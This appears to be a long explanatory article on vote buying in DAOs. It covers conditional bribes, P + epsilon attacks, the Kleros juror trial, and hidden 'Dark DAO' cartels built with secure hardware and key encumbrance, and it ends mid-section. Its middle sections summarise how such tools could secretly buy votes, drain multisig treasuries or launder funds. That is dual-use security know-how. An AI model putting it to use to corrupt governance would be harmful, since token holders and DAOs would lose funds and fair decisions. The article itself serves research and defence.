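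Suppose one person has 100 tokens and 100 other people have one token each. Under ordinary voting, the 100 small holders together have only half the votes. Under quadratic voting, they have 100 of the 110 votes, and a buyer needs only 56 small holders for a majority. If each asks for $5, the buyer pays $280.

The saving disappears if small holders charge more as their votes gain power. Each small holder's share of the vote has risen from 0.5% to 0.91%. If their price rose in proportion, to about $9.09, the same 56 votes would cost $509, roughly what that share of the vote would have cost before. Austgen and colleagues expect prices to rise in groups whose members take governance seriously, and to stay the same where people give it little attention.

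Quadratic voting also rewards people for splitting their tokens. Someone with 256 tokens in one account has a weight of 16. The same tokens spread over 64 accounts, with 4 in each, have a total weight of 128, eight times as much. Checking identities prevents one person from opening 64 accounts, but a large holder could still lend tokens to 63 other people and pay them to vote as asked. Lending on that scale would normally be risky, but the paper describes how a program could make sure the borrowers vote as agreed and return the tokens.

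### A corrupt vote or a visible market?

Supporters of open vote buying argue that anyone may already buy tokens to gain votes in a DAO, so there is no reason to forbid renting the votes alone. Some delegates in *DAO Discussion* considered renting out votes part of a holder's rights. Renting also gives people an income from tokens they weren't using, and Curve shows that a community can tolerate it. Fábrega and colleagues note that buying shareholders' votes in companies is increasingly legal, which lends the argument some support.

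Unlike people who buy tokens, people who rent votes can vote for something that damages the DAO without losing money on the tokens. The Arbitrum buyer controlled $6.5 million worth of tokens with only $10,000 at risk.

An auction tends to favour whoever has the most to gain individually, so it may not answer this objection, even though opponents can bid for the votes too. Suppose a proposal would give one company $100,000 and cost 10,000 token holders $20 each, or $200,000 in total. The company could bid up to $100,000. To outbid it, the holders would have to raise more than that together, but each would do best to let the others pay. The company could therefore win even though the proposal does twice as much harm as good. LobbyFi's team can refuse to sell votes on such a proposal, but then the outcome depends on the team's judgement rather than the market.

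Curve's payments are easier to defend than payments for votes in a committee election. Curve's voters are dividing up a subsidy, and the amount a project will pay gives some indication of how much the subsidy is worth to it. Even so, Colebrander and Nave warn that these payments favour wealthier projects and encourage holders to vote for whatever pays them most. In a committee election, a candidate's ability to raise 5 ether gives little indication of how well they would oversee spending.

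Delegates who preferred an open market to a hidden one pointed out that they had learned who bought the Arbitrum votes and for whom. Because the ballot was shielded, this advantage came partly from Schiarizzi's willingness to disclose what the buyer had told him. Openness also doesn't settle whether a result is legitimate. The delegate who opposed banning LobbyFi in *DAO Discussion* still worried that if a candidate won by fewer votes than LobbyFi controlled, people would always wonder whether the DAO had chosen the best person.

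Hacking Distributed concluded, more radically, that DAOs should treat votes as signals of opinion and not let them decide anything directly. People who dislike a change to a blockchain's software can keep running the old version, a way out that a binding vote does not give them. Keeping the old version works less well for a shared treasury, because it cannot recover money that the DAO has already spent.

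## Bribes that cost the briber almost nothing

The Arbitrum buyer paid for a whole block of votes, whether or not they would change the result. A briber can spend much less with a conditional bribe, where the payment depends on how others vote or on the result, as well as on what the bribed person does. In theory, the briber can pay almost nothing and still get voters to pass a proposal that harms every one of them.

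### Paying well only for a decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a property developer who wants to buy a green space that three neighbours own together. The neighbours decide by majority vote whether to sell. The developer offers a very low price and plans to crowd the land with houses, so all three would lose by selling.

Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $1,000. The developer promises each of them $1 for voting yes, plus another $1,000 if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive when exactly one of the other two neighbours also votes yes. The table shows how much one neighbour gains or loses.

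| Other neighbours voting yes | This neighbour votes yes | This neighbour votes no |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $0 |
| One | $1 | $0 |
| Both | −$999 | −$1,000 |

In the middle row, a yes vote causes the sale and costs the neighbour $1,000, but the developer pays $1,001. Voting yes is better by $1 in every row, which makes it a dominant strategy, the game theorists' term for a choice that is best whatever the others do. All three neighbours therefore vote yes. The sale would still pass if any one of them had voted no, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only $3 in total. The neighbours lose $3,000.

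The developer could do this even if the sale were worth only $100 to them. A single owner facing a $1,000 loss would refuse any bribe below $1,000. A committee can be much cheaper to corrupt than one person, because each member knows that the others can pass the proposal anyway.

Dal Bó showed that the scheme works for committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Under majority rule, the developer only has to make offers to one more member than a majority, which is 52 in a committee of 101. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours $1,001 each.

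### The P + epsilon attack

A similar bribe works on people who don't care about the result but want to vote with the majority. Some oracles create this incentive deliberately. In SchellingCoin, a proposed system, people vote on whether a statement is true, and those in the majority get a reward. If they all expect the others to vote honestly, voting honestly is the best way to earn the reward. Oxford Law Blogs describes the same logic in two later systems, the oracle UMA and the dispute service Kleros.

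*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to attack such systems that the researcher Andrew Miller found. Suppose 101 people vote on a false statement, and everyone in the majority receives a reward, P, of $10. The attacker wants the result to be "true", so they promise each person who votes "true" $11 if "false" wins and nothing if "true" wins. The $11 is P plus a small extra amount, epsilon, which here is $1. The table gives one voter's payoff before and after the offer.

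| How the other 100 people vote | Vote false | Vote true, before the offer | Vote true, after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most vote false | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most vote true | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| They split 50–50 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Before the offer, voters do best by voting with the majority. After the offer, voting true pays more in the first two rows and the same in the third, a row that Buterin's simpler table leaves out. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail gains $1 by joining it. If everyone follows this reasoning, true wins and the attacker owes nothing.

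The attacker must still have enough money to pay if the attack fails. The attacker owes the most, $550, if it fails narrowly, with 50 people voting true. A smart contract would have to hold that amount until the vote ended.

Buterin discussed making the attack more expensive by requiring voters to put down a deposit, which they would lose if they were in the minority in a close vote. If the deposit were $1,000, the bribe would have to exceed $1,010. To offer 50 people $1,011 each, the contract would need to hold $50,550. A successful attack would still be free, so deposits only stop attackers who cannot raise the money.

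Another defence is to let voters in the next round decide who deserved a reward in this one. An attacker would then have to corrupt all the later rounds too. But Buterin warned that this defence is fragile, because if voters expect the attacker to win some future round by actually paying for it, they have a reason to cooperate in every round before it.

Buterin applied the same reasoning to the computers that maintain a blockchain. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) includes bribes with the opposite condition, which pay only if the attack succeeds.

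### Why the briber need not pay

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives a general account of promises like these. In its model, an outsider cannot change the rules of a game or punish anyone, but can reliably promise to pay players depending on what they all do. The "k" is the most the outsider will have to pay once the players respond to the promise.

In one of their examples, two people must each choose between a fast and a slow computer. A person alone on the fast computer gets 6, and a person alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same computer, each gets half as much. An outsider who wants them to choose different computers promises the first person 10 if both choose the fast one, and the second person 10 if both choose the slow one. The first person now does best on the fast computer and the second on the slow one, whatever the other does, so they choose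 different computers and the outsider pays nothing.

For a given outcome z, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest price is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is that player's part in the outcome, z₋ᵢ is everyone else's part, and xᵢ is any choice player i could make instead. The formula adds up the most each player could gain by departing from the outcome while everyone else sticks to it. The price is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium.

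Both bribes can be nearly free because the briber only has to get people to choose an equilibrium they would normally avoid. If all three neighbours are voting yes, none of them can stop the sale by switching, so this is an equilibrium even without a bribe. The same is true when everyone votes for a false answer in SchellingCoin. But getting exactly two neighbours to vote yes would cost $2,000, because each of those two could save $1,000 by switching to no.

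In *Manipulation in Games?*, Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues showed how an outsider can use such promises to harm the players. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two bank robbers will each testify against the other and serve three years. If both confessed instead, each would serve four. A police commander promises two years off for a robber who confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus some of the loot for one who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing is now at least as good for each robber as any other choice, whatever the other does. Both confess, so the commander owes them nothing, and they serve eight years in total instead of six. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies outsiders who use binding offers to extract fees from the players, who may end up worse off.

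### A believable budget

The neighbours must believe that the developer could pay $2,002, the amount due if exactly two of them voted yes. In a committee of 101 members who each stood to lose the same amount as a neighbour, the developer would need $51,051 to cover 51 decisive votes. Dal Bó suggested that a large company could make such promises believable by building a reputation over decades of dealing with legislatures.

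In an earlier version of the paper, *Bribing Voters* (2000), Dal Bó noted that a briber might save money if the committee overestimated the briber's wealth. A smart contract makes such a bluff difficult because anyone can check how much it holds. But locking up the money is fairly cheap, since $51,051 earning 3% a year would yield only about $59 in two weeks.

### Rival bribers

An attacker's gain is often someone else's loss, and *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers what would happen if the other side offered bribes too. Suppose the attacker still promises $11 to each person who votes true, payable only if false wins, and a rival promises $20 to each person who votes false, payable only if true wins. The winning side pays nothing, but the losing side could owe money to almost half the voters, up to $550 for the attacker or $1,000 for the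 rival. Each side can improve its chances by raising its bribe, but then it owes more if it loses.

Voters now earn most by ending up on the losing side, so they will be willing to choose either side only if the contest is close enough that both might lose. The losing briber is therefore likely to pay close to the maximum. The post tentatively suggests that voters would choose at random, with probabilities in proportion to the bribes. But if 101 people each voted false with a probability of 20/31, or about 65%, false would almost certainly win, and everyone would then prefer to vote true and collect $11.

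*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004) models rivals who take turns bidding for votes and know each other's budgets. In an example with three voters, one side has 90 to spend and the other has 30. If they can only buy votes directly, the richer side wins without paying, because the poorer side knows it would lose and doesn't bid. If the poorer side can also make campaign promises, which it must honour only if it wins, it can promise each voter 10 at no risk. The richer side then has to pay 10 to each of two voters to win. So a rival that is certain to lose can still make bribery more expensive.

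Dal Bó agreed that competition between bribers can end free capture, but argued that free capture may survive if entering the contest costs even a little. Potential rivals may stay out if they expect competition to use up whatever they could gain.

### Voters who coordinate

The neighbours cannot protect themselves just by agreeing to vote no, because each would still gain $1 by breaking the agreement. A binding agreement that made anyone who voted yes pay the others $2,000 could work, because the developer's offer would no longer be enough. Dal Bó suggested that political parties can help legislators enforce such agreements. The neighbours could also use a smart contract to hold deposits that they would lose by voting yes.

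They could change the voting rule instead. Dal Bó considered a committee that can hold a secret vote on switching to unanimity before it votes on the sale. The developer then has to pay some members to block the switch:

- If the switch needs all three votes, the developer must compensate one neighbour, at a cost of about $1,000.
- If it needs two votes, the developer must compensate two neighbours, at a cost of about $2,000.
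- If any one neighbour can demand it, the developer must compensate all three, at a cost of about $3,000.

The last rule gives the most protection, but it also gives every member a veto, which would make it hard for most committees to decide anything.

SchellingCoin voters could try to take the attacker's money while still making the correct answer, false, win. If 51 vote false and 50 vote true, false wins, and the group collects $510 in rewards and $550 in bribes. Nobody can gain by switching their vote, but everyone has to know which way to vote. Buterin pointed out that if they choose at random instead, each person does better by always voting true, and the plan fails. The attacker could also disrupt the exact split by paying one cent for every true vote, whatever the result, which would cost only $1.01 if all 101 people accepted.

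A reply to the bidding-wars post describes another defence, for systems that allow appeals and divide a fixed reward among the winners. Voters in these systems can gain by forcing an appeal, hoping that the attacker will run out of money before the next round.

### A personal cost of voting wrongly

Some people dislike voting for a bad proposal even when their vote makes no difference. Legislators may also lose support at home. Suppose voting yes costs each neighbour $300 in this way, on top of any loss from the sale. When all three vote yes, each could save $300 by switching to no, so Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives a price of $900, the same figure Dal Bó reached. If the personal cost were more than $2,000, it would be cheaper to get only two yes votes and fully compensate those two neighbours for both losses.

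The personal penalty for voting yes also affects whether votes should be secret. If individual votes are hidden, the developer cannot pay only for decisive votes and might instead promise two neighbours slightly more than $1,000 each if the sale passes. This raises the price from $3 to about $2,000, so secrecy helps when people face no personal penalty for voting yes. But secrecy stops constituents from holding their representatives to account. Dal Bó therefore favoured secret ballots in general elections and public votes in legislatures whose members answer to well-informed constituents. Many DAOs have public votes but let people use pseudonyms, so a briber can see the votes while the voters face little public pressure.

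### More than one equilibrium

A simpler bribe may fail because it leaves the voters with another equilibrium. Suppose the developer offers $1 for every yes vote, with no extra payment for a decisive one. Everyone voting yes is still an equilibrium, but so is one neighbour taking the dollar while the other two vote no. Neither of those two wants to switch, because a second yes vote would cause the sale.

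Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2023), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, calculated the cheapest bribes that guarantee that a proposal passes in every equilibrium. The buyer can pay each member only for that member's own vote. In their example, a proposal needs two votes from a committee of three. Each member knows their own loss if it passes, but the buyer and the other members know only that the loss is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The figures below use units of $1,000.

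A buyer who approaches only two members needs both votes, and either member might have the maximum loss. The buyer therefore has to offer each of them $1,000, for a total of $2,000.

It is cheaper to approach all three. Suppose each member votes yes if their loss is below a cutoff v. One member's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has a probability of 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore has an expected cost of

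v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

from voting yes. This cost is highest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about $296. If the bribe is slightly higher, it exceeds the expected cost at every possible cutoff. The only remaining equilibrium is for all three to vote yes. The buyer pays about $889 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two.

For larger committees, Louis-Sidois and Musolff found that a vote buyer spends the least by bribing at least about 50% more people than the number of votes needed, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. If a proposal needs 100 votes, that means bribing at least 149 people. The extra bribes make each member less likely to cast the deciding vote, so each will accept a smaller bribe.

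Dal Bó's offer would still cost only $3 in the three-member example, because the promised $1,000 covers even the largest possible loss. A briber who can't make payments depend on how everyone votes would have to pay $886 more.

### What a smart contract adds

Monderer and Tennenholtz assumed that the outsider can see every player's actions and that the players trust the outsider to pay. A smart contract can meet both conditions when votes are public on its blockchain. It can count the votes, identify the decisive ones, and pay from money it already holds. A briber with no reputation can therefore make the kind of promise that Dal Bó expected from an established company.

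A contract also makes it easier to offer a complicated bribe to many people. Dal Bó thought that such offers might be hard to explain quickly and safely, and that rigging a general election with them would probably require advertising in the mass media. On a blockchain, a briber can use one contract to make the same precise offer to thousands of account holders. But the briber's opponents can read the contract too, and may respond with a counter-bribe or a binding agreement of their own.

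### Bribing jurors to call a cat a dog

People have carried out P + epsilon attacks with smart contracts. The best-documented ones took place in 2018, during a trial of Kleros, which pays randomly chosen jurors to settle disputes. Jurors deposit a token called PNK, and those who vote against the final majority lose some of their deposit to those who vote with the majority. In the trial, called "Doges on Trial", jurors decided whether pictures showed a Doge, the Shiba Inu dog from an internet meme. Kleros encouraged attacks on the system by offering rewards to people who got cat pictures accepted.

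Kleros's published analysis of the trial covers seven disputes in which smart contracts guaranteed P + epsilon bribes. In the rounds where accepting the bribe could not leave a juror worse off, jurors cast 163 votes, and only 33 (20%) went to the briber's side. The largest dispute went through five appeals, and the briber lost the last round by 98 votes to 24. In another, the briber won the first two rounds, but someone appealed to a third round with no bribe, and the briber's side lost 14–0.

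Appeals also made the attacks more expensive. If all but one juror took the bribe and an appeal reversed the result, the one honest juror would collect everyone else's lost deposits, so the bribe had to be large enough to compete with that reward. The amount a briber had to lock up therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of jurors. In the largest dispute, the briber avoided this by paying only for votes in whichever round turned out to be the last. But this gave jurors in earlier rounds a reason to refuse the bribe if they expected an appeal to defeat the briber.

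Kleros calculated that if half the tokens had belonged to people willing to take the bribes, the chance of so few jurors accepting them would have been less than one in a million. That calculation treats each vote as independent, but only 49 accounts had put down deposits during the trial, and eight of the ten jurors who voted more than once in these disputes always voted the same way. Kleros acknowledged that the last vote in the largest dispute was more like a census of this small group. In *Doges on Trial Part 3*, Kleros concluded that the trial had shown "a fair amount of resistance" to P + epsilon attacks. The result may not apply to jurors who care less about the project or have more money at stake.

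Some jurors said that the bribes were too small. Kleros suggested that others may have wanted the project to succeed, or found the offer too complicated to be worth the effort. Even jurors who understood it might have suspected that the briber's contract contained a mistake or a hidden way to avoid paying. A contract removes the need to trust the briber only for people who can check its code or trust someone else to check it. Bribes promised without a contract also won few votes in the trial.

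The idea has reportedly also been used without a blockchain. According to a reply to the bidding-wars post, one side in the takeover battle behind *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* made what was essentially a P + epsilon offer to shareholders, and the other side responded with its own.

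## Hidden vote buying with secure hardware

The Arbitrum delegates could argue about LobbyFi because it sold votes openly. A buyer who wants to avoid such an argument can move the deal into secure hardware. Hacking Distributed called the result a Dark DAO in 2018 and defined it as a "decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely". Outsiders, and possibly even its creator, cannot tell who belongs to it, how many votes it controls or what it plans to do with them.

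In 2023, Austgen and colleagues defined a Dark DAO more broadly in *DAO Decentralization*, as any DAO whose purpose is to subvert the credentials of an identity system, whether or not the credentials are used for voting. A Dark DAO must be opaque, meaning that its members look like any other credential holders on the blockchain. The exchange must be fair, so that a seller receives the money if and only if the buyer gets the agreed use of the credential. Its scope must also be bounded, so that the seller gives up nothing else except agreed costs such as transaction fees. The CarbonVote contract offered a fair exchange, but anyone could see it, and sellers had to lock up their ether until the vote ended.

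### How buyer and seller check each other

In the 2018 design, the seller runs a cryptocurrency wallet inside an enclave. The wallet works normally except that it votes only as the buyer's rule requires. The seller uses remote attestation to prove that this wallet is running and that it holds a certain number of coins. The buyer runs a program in another enclave and uses attestation to prove to the seller that the program will pay after the vote. The buyer and seller both have to trust the hardware, but not each other.

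The buyer's program keeps a list of sellers and adds up their coins. Until voting closes, it regularly posts a short cryptographic summary of what it owes them on the blockchain. The summary does not name the sellers, but each of them can use it to prove what they are owed. When voting closes, the program pays each seller who still has their coins and has not changed their vote.

The buyer doesn't need to see the list or even the total, and a seller doesn't need to know who is buying or who else is selling. The cartel's software runs outside the blockchain, so the people who process transactions can't identify and block its members, though they might block an open vote-buying contract.

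The main practical obstacle in 2018 was that software for Intel's SGX enclaves needed a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to approve a vote-buying cartel. Hacking Distributed predicted that hardware from other makers would eventually remove this obstacle.

### Key encumbrance

A seller who has a copy of the private key can use it to override the vote they sold. To prevent this, the buyer needs key encumbrance, which puts the key under a program's control so that even its owner can sign only what the program allows.

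Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, gave this idea an exact definition and built a wallet around it. No user or administrator ever knows an encumbered key. A program generates it and controls how people use it through a policy, which is a function:

Γ(P, m, st) → {0, 1}

Here P is the person asking for a signature, m is the message they want to sign, and st is the current state of the system. P may obtain a signature on m if the result is 1, but not if it is 0. The state has three parts: the wallet's own records, such as the messages it has already signed; facts from an oracle, such as the time or the current state of a blockchain; and any information that P supplies with the request. Almost everything an account does on a blockchain requires a signature, so a rule about signatures can control almost all of it.

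A second function, β, determines who may change the policy. In the Liquefaction wallet, only one person at a time can control an asset. People can pass on only the access they have, and they can't take it back until an agreed time. An owner therefore can't sell the same vote to two buyers or cancel a sale after receiving the money.

### Keeping the coins and renting out the vote

Suppose an owner has 10,000 tokens worth $2 each in an encumbered account. A buyer pays $30, or 0.15% of the tokens' value, for the right to vote with them on Proposal 12. The table shows the value of Γ for each request.

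| Who asks for the signature | Send the tokens elsewhere | Vote on Proposal 12 | Vote on Proposal 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, before the sale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Owner, after the sale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer, before the sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer, after the sale | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sale gives the buyer only the right to cast the owner's vote on one proposal. The buyer can never take the tokens, and the owner can still spend them and vote on everything else. The DAO receives a valid vote from an account that has belonged to the same person all along.

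Many DAOs count the tokens that each account held when the proposal opened. In such a DAO, the owner could sell all 10,000 tokens the next day and the vote buyer could still vote with them. Neither would then lose anything if the proposal ruined the DAO. If the DAO instead counted tokens when voting closed, the policy would also have to stop the owner from moving them before then.

The owner might try to cheat by signing a vote before the sale and submitting it afterward. The wallet can prevent this by checking its records and refusing the sale if it has already signed a vote on Proposal 12. On some voting sites, the ballot also includes a code that depends on the proposal's exact wording and creation time, so nobody can sign a ballot before the proposal exists.

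Encumbrance makes it hard to sell a vote on impulse. The program has to generate the key itself, so a seller with an ordinary wallet must open a new account and move their tokens there. If the DAO counts tokens when the proposal opens, the seller must do this beforehand, so a Dark DAO has to recruit most of its members before they know which votes they will be selling.

### What secrecy adds

A hidden cartel's program could collect members until they held enough of a DAO's tokens to win, say 20%, and only then start voting. If it never reached that threshold, the cartel could disband without anyone outside knowing it had existed. An open contract would give the DAO time to respond while the cartel was still collecting members.

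The program can also reveal selected facts. According to *DAO Decentralization*, it could prove that its members held at least 10% of the tokens without identifying any of them. Such a proof might frighten other voters or persuade them to join. Even a Dark DAO with hardly any members could make people doubt a result, because they could not check how small it was.

Secrecy also makes false-flag schemes possible. In an example from Hacking Distributed, Bob expects to lose an election to Alice, so he runs a Dark DAO that buys votes for her. When people find out, they may reject her victory as corrupt. If a DAO cancelled every election in which someone bought votes, losing candidates would have a reason to buy votes for their opponents.

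Members can also profit from advance warning of an attack by short selling, which means borrowing coins, selling them, and buying them back later to repay the lender. If a member borrows 1,000 coins, sells them at $10 each, and buys them back at $7, the profit is $3,000 before fees. *DAO Decentralization* describes a cartel that short sells a digital currency together, votes for something that lowers its price, and shares the profit. Such a cartel doesn't need an outside briber to pay its members.

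Hacking Distributed called one version of this the "Fishy DAO", after a video game in which a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. The cartel would attack a blockchain, let its members profit from the fall in price, and use the publicity to recruit more people for a larger attack. If too few people joined, it would refund those who had, perhaps keeping a little of their money to encourage them to recruit others next time. The plan depends on secrecy, because if traders could watch the membership grow, the price would fall before the attack and leave little profit. Even a hidden cartel might be detected, since many members short selling at once would push the price down.

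A member could also leak the warning. Hacking Distributed proposed messages that members could verify but also forge, so an outsider could not tell whether a leaked one was real. But *Liquefaction* explains that key encumbrance can defeat such forgeable proofs. A member whose key is inside an enclave can show that they could not have used it to forge the message, which makes the leak believable again. To prevent this, the cartel would have to make its members prove that they have full access to their keys, the same defence a DAO might use against the cartel.

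Vote buyers have to attract sellers, so some facts are hard to hide. In the 2023 prototype, offers were public but acceptances were not. A DAO could therefore see the most that buyers were prepared to spend, but not how many votes they had bought.

### The prototypes on Oasis Sapphire

Austgen and colleagues built the first complete Dark DAO in 2023, following the design in the 2018 blog post. They used Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs smart contracts inside TEEs and keeps their data private. Developers can write ordinary contract code for Sapphire without knowing how to program a TEE.

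Their prototype bought votes on Snapshot, a website where more than 28,000 groups had set up voting pages. Snapshot accepts signed messages as votes and lets voters change them until the poll closes, so the buyer needs control of the seller's key. After a seller handed over the right to vote on a proposal, the program reserved the payment and let the buyer sign the vote.

At October 2023 prices, a seller paid about a fifth of a cent in Sapphire fees to set up an account and about an eighth of a cent for each sale. The buyer could put the necessary contracts on Sapphire for about two cents. Moving tokens into the new account would have cost about $1.42 in Ethereum fees. A seller with $950 worth of tokens could have recovered the Ethereum fees in one sale at the 0.15% rate that the Arbitrum buyer paid.

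Sapphire hides a contract's contents but shows the sender and recipient of every transaction. A contract's pattern of reading and writing its stored data can also leak information. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked perfectly and did not study leaks of this kind.

The buyer also saw the address behind each vote they bought. A DAO could pose as a buyer to find these addresses, but it would learn only about the votes it paid for, and it would be putting money into the market it wanted to close. Banning the addresses would do little good, because their owners could move the tokens to other addresses.

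A second prototype, Dark DAO "Lite", was easier to use but less private. People deposited their DAO tokens in new accounts that the program controlled, and received a tradable claim token for each token deposited. For each proposal, the program auctioned all the deposited votes as a block, and the proceeds raised the value of the claim tokens. People who didn't want to use Sapphire could buy claim tokens on an exchange. The claim tokens resemble the VOTECOIN from the CarbonVote attack, except that VOTECOIN always stood for a yes vote, while this program sold its votes to the highest bidder.

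Depositing tokens in Dark DAO Lite and withdrawing them cost about $7.80 in total, almost all of it in Ethereum fees. Anyone could count the claim tokens to work out how many votes were for sale. The winner of an auction saw every account in the pool. An investigator could also discover accounts by repeatedly depositing and withdrawing tokens, since a withdrawal might come from someone else's deposit and reveal its address. The prototype made this harder by paying out the oldest deposits first, and a waiting period would force the investigator to tie up more money.

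The 2024 Liquefaction wallet extended the same method to other uses. Adding a rule to a wallet cost about a tenth of a cent. Sending ordinary Ethereum transactions was slow because the wallet had to confirm each one before it could sign the next. In 160 trials, this took an average of 49 seconds when the wallet accepted the newest block immediately, and more than 17 minutes when it waited for Ethereum to finalize the block. Votes on Snapshot avoid this delay because they are only signed messages.

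Other people could still see an account's coins and transactions, but not who controlled them. A buyer who submitted a vote personally would learn the account's address, but could avoid this by having another enclave submit it. Someone with access to a wallet could also put their own login key in an enclave and resell that access without the wallet detecting it, so an owner who sold a vote might never know who finally used it.

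Nobody can spend the money in an encumbered account if the hardware network shuts down. Austgen and colleagues therefore designed a backup system that would release the keys to the account creators if the network failed for a long time, such as a week. The creators could then recover their money, but they would also be free of any promises the wallet was enforcing.

### Renting an identity or selling locked tokens

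Designers of blockchain systems usually assume that one person controls each address, because anyone who shares a private key risks losing their money. *Liquefaction* calls this the "single-entity address-ownership" assumption. Key encumbrance undermines it by letting people who don't trust each other share an address safely, without leaving direct evidence on the blockchain.

Locked tokens depend on the assumption that an account's owner cannot sell control of it. A new project may give its founders tokens they cannot transfer for a year, to give them a reason to stay and make the project succeed. A founder with an encumbered account could sell control of the tokens on the first day. The blockchain would still show the tokens in the founder's account, so other investors would wrongly believe that the founder had something to lose. Some projects refuse to give locked tokens to smart contracts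 because contracts could resell them, but this does not exclude encumbered accounts, which look like ordinary people's accounts.

"Soulbound" tokens are digital certificates that their owners cannot transfer, such as proof of membership or a qualification. To test whether someone could rent one out, the researchers worked with Flashbots, a company that had issued such tokens to its employees. Flashbots sent one to an encumbered account. The researchers could then have upgraded the wallet to sell access to it, but they gave the key to a real employee instead.

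One example on Hacking Distributed is a basic income paid to anyone with a certain kind of digital identity. If it paid $50 a week, or $2,600 a year, someone who needed money now might sell a year of payments for $2,000 to a richer person who can wait. Similarly, a borrower with bad credit could rent the identity of someone with good credit.

These sales are harder to enforce if people can replace their keys. A seller could take the $2,000, then prove their identity at an office and cancel the old key. Hacking Distributed suggested that the buyer might demand collateral, or hire someone to put legal or physical pressure on the seller. A program can guarantee the sale by itself only if the identity system recognises nothing except control of the key.

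Rented identities could also help people launder money. In a privacy pool, users mix their transactions so that others cannot trace them, and some pools might admit only people who can show they are not under sanctions. In an example from *DAO Decentralization*, a member lets an outsider use their address in return for 1% of the money it receives. If $10,000 arrives, the program lets the outsider move $9,900 and the member keep $100.

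*Liquefaction* also describes how to steal from a shared treasury that requires several people's signatures. Approaching the other signers is normally dangerous because one of them might report the plan. With encumbered keys, each signer could secretly tell a program that they were willing, and the program would sign the transfer only if enough of them agreed. A program could similarly pay a secret bounty by keeping the money in an account whose address nobody knew and giving the account's key to whoever completed the task. This would hide the payment, but whoever offered the bounty would still have to advertise the task.

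### Useful forms of the same device

Key encumbrance also has harmless uses, some of which came before the Dark DAO prototypes. In *DelegaTEE*, Matetic, Schneider and colleagues (2018) used enclaves to let people lend their online accounts without revealing their passwords. The owner could limit what the borrower did, much as a vote seller can keep a buyer from moving the seller's coins.

Secrecy can also help a group bidding at an auction. ConstitutionDAO raised money to bid more than $40 million for an early printed copy of the U.S. Constitution. Everyone could see how much it had, and a hedge-fund manager narrowly outbid it. Austgen and colleagues think this openness was partly to blame. With encumbered accounts, donors could have committed their money without showing rival bidders the total.

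Encumbrance can also protect someone who receives coins they don't want. Anyone can send coins from a sanctioned address to a stranger, who may then have trouble with an exchange. An encumbered wallet can block the spending of deposits that its owner did not approve in advance, and prove that the owner never had access to those coins.

*Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) uses key encumbrance to let smart contracts on one blockchain manage coins on others, including Bitcoin. Its system splits each key among a committee instead of relying mainly on a TEE. The company behind Oasis Sapphire has put many of its components into a wallet toolkit. *PASS* (2026) describes another wallet that enforces private rules inside a TEE, without the Oasis contracts that Liquefaction needs. As such wallets become more common, a vote buyer may find more people whose keys are already encumbered.

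It is not always clear whether a use counts as an attack. Selling locked tokens early might help an employee who needs money for an emergency, but it misleads investors who relied on the lock. *Liquefaction* describes the judgment as subjective and gives public markets for DAO votes as an example of the disagreement.

### Has anyone run a Dark DAO?

In 2023, Austgen and colleagues considered Dark DAOs a realistic future threat but not a current one, mainly because a briber could still deal directly with the few large holders who controlled most DAOs, and also because taking part was risky. They released their code so that DAOs could prepare. By 2024 they thought key encumbrance was likely to be used in practice, and they privately warned three large DAOs, Lido, Optimism and Arbitrum.

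An attack in July 2026 partly supports their judgement. Rekt's *BonkDAO* (2026) recounts how someone spent $4.4 million on just over 1% of the supply of BONK, a digital currency, and used the tokens to help pass a proposal that transferred the DAO's treasury of about $19.3 million. Seven accounts decided the vote, while 18,000 members did not take part. Buying tokens on the market was enough, so the attacker didn't need a hidden cartel.

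But the same case suggests that hidden vote buying could be useful even before voting power is widely spread. At the rate from the Arbitrum election, renting $4.4 million worth of tokens would have cost only $6,600. The votes would also have come from existing holders' accounts, which might have looked less suspicious than one new account with a huge balance. A Dark DAO would have to find enough holders willing to rent out their votes at that price, but it might not need thousands of them when turnout is as low as BonkDAO's.

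As of December 2026, no working Dark DAO appears to be publicly known outside research. The services that Colebrander and Nave studied, such as LobbyFi, operate openly, so they are evidence of demand for votes but not of secret vote buying.

Voting records alone could not prove that a Dark DAO existed. If hundreds of inactive accounts suddenly voted the same way, a cartel might have bought their votes, but a popular delegate might also have persuaded them. A contract on Sapphire with offers for votes in a real DAO would be better evidence that someone was trying to buy them. To show that votes were actually bought, investigators could sell one and record the payment and the vote. A member might also reveal the scheme, or its operator might publish a proof of how many tokens the scheme controlled. Because the scheme could be a false flag, none of this evidence would necessarily identify who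 was behind it.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against the existence of large Dark DAOs than of small ones. A cartel with thousands of members would have to advertise widely, and some of them would probably talk. One that rented a few dozen large accounts could stay hidden much more easily.

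## Whether a voter can be kept free to break the deal

A secret ballot lets voters take a bribe and still vote as they like without getting caught, so a buyer has little reason to pay. This protection doesn't depend on voters refusing bribes.

Hiding votes only until a poll closes, as Arbitrum's shielded ballot did, is not enough, because a smart contract can pay after the votes become public.

### Receipts and coercion

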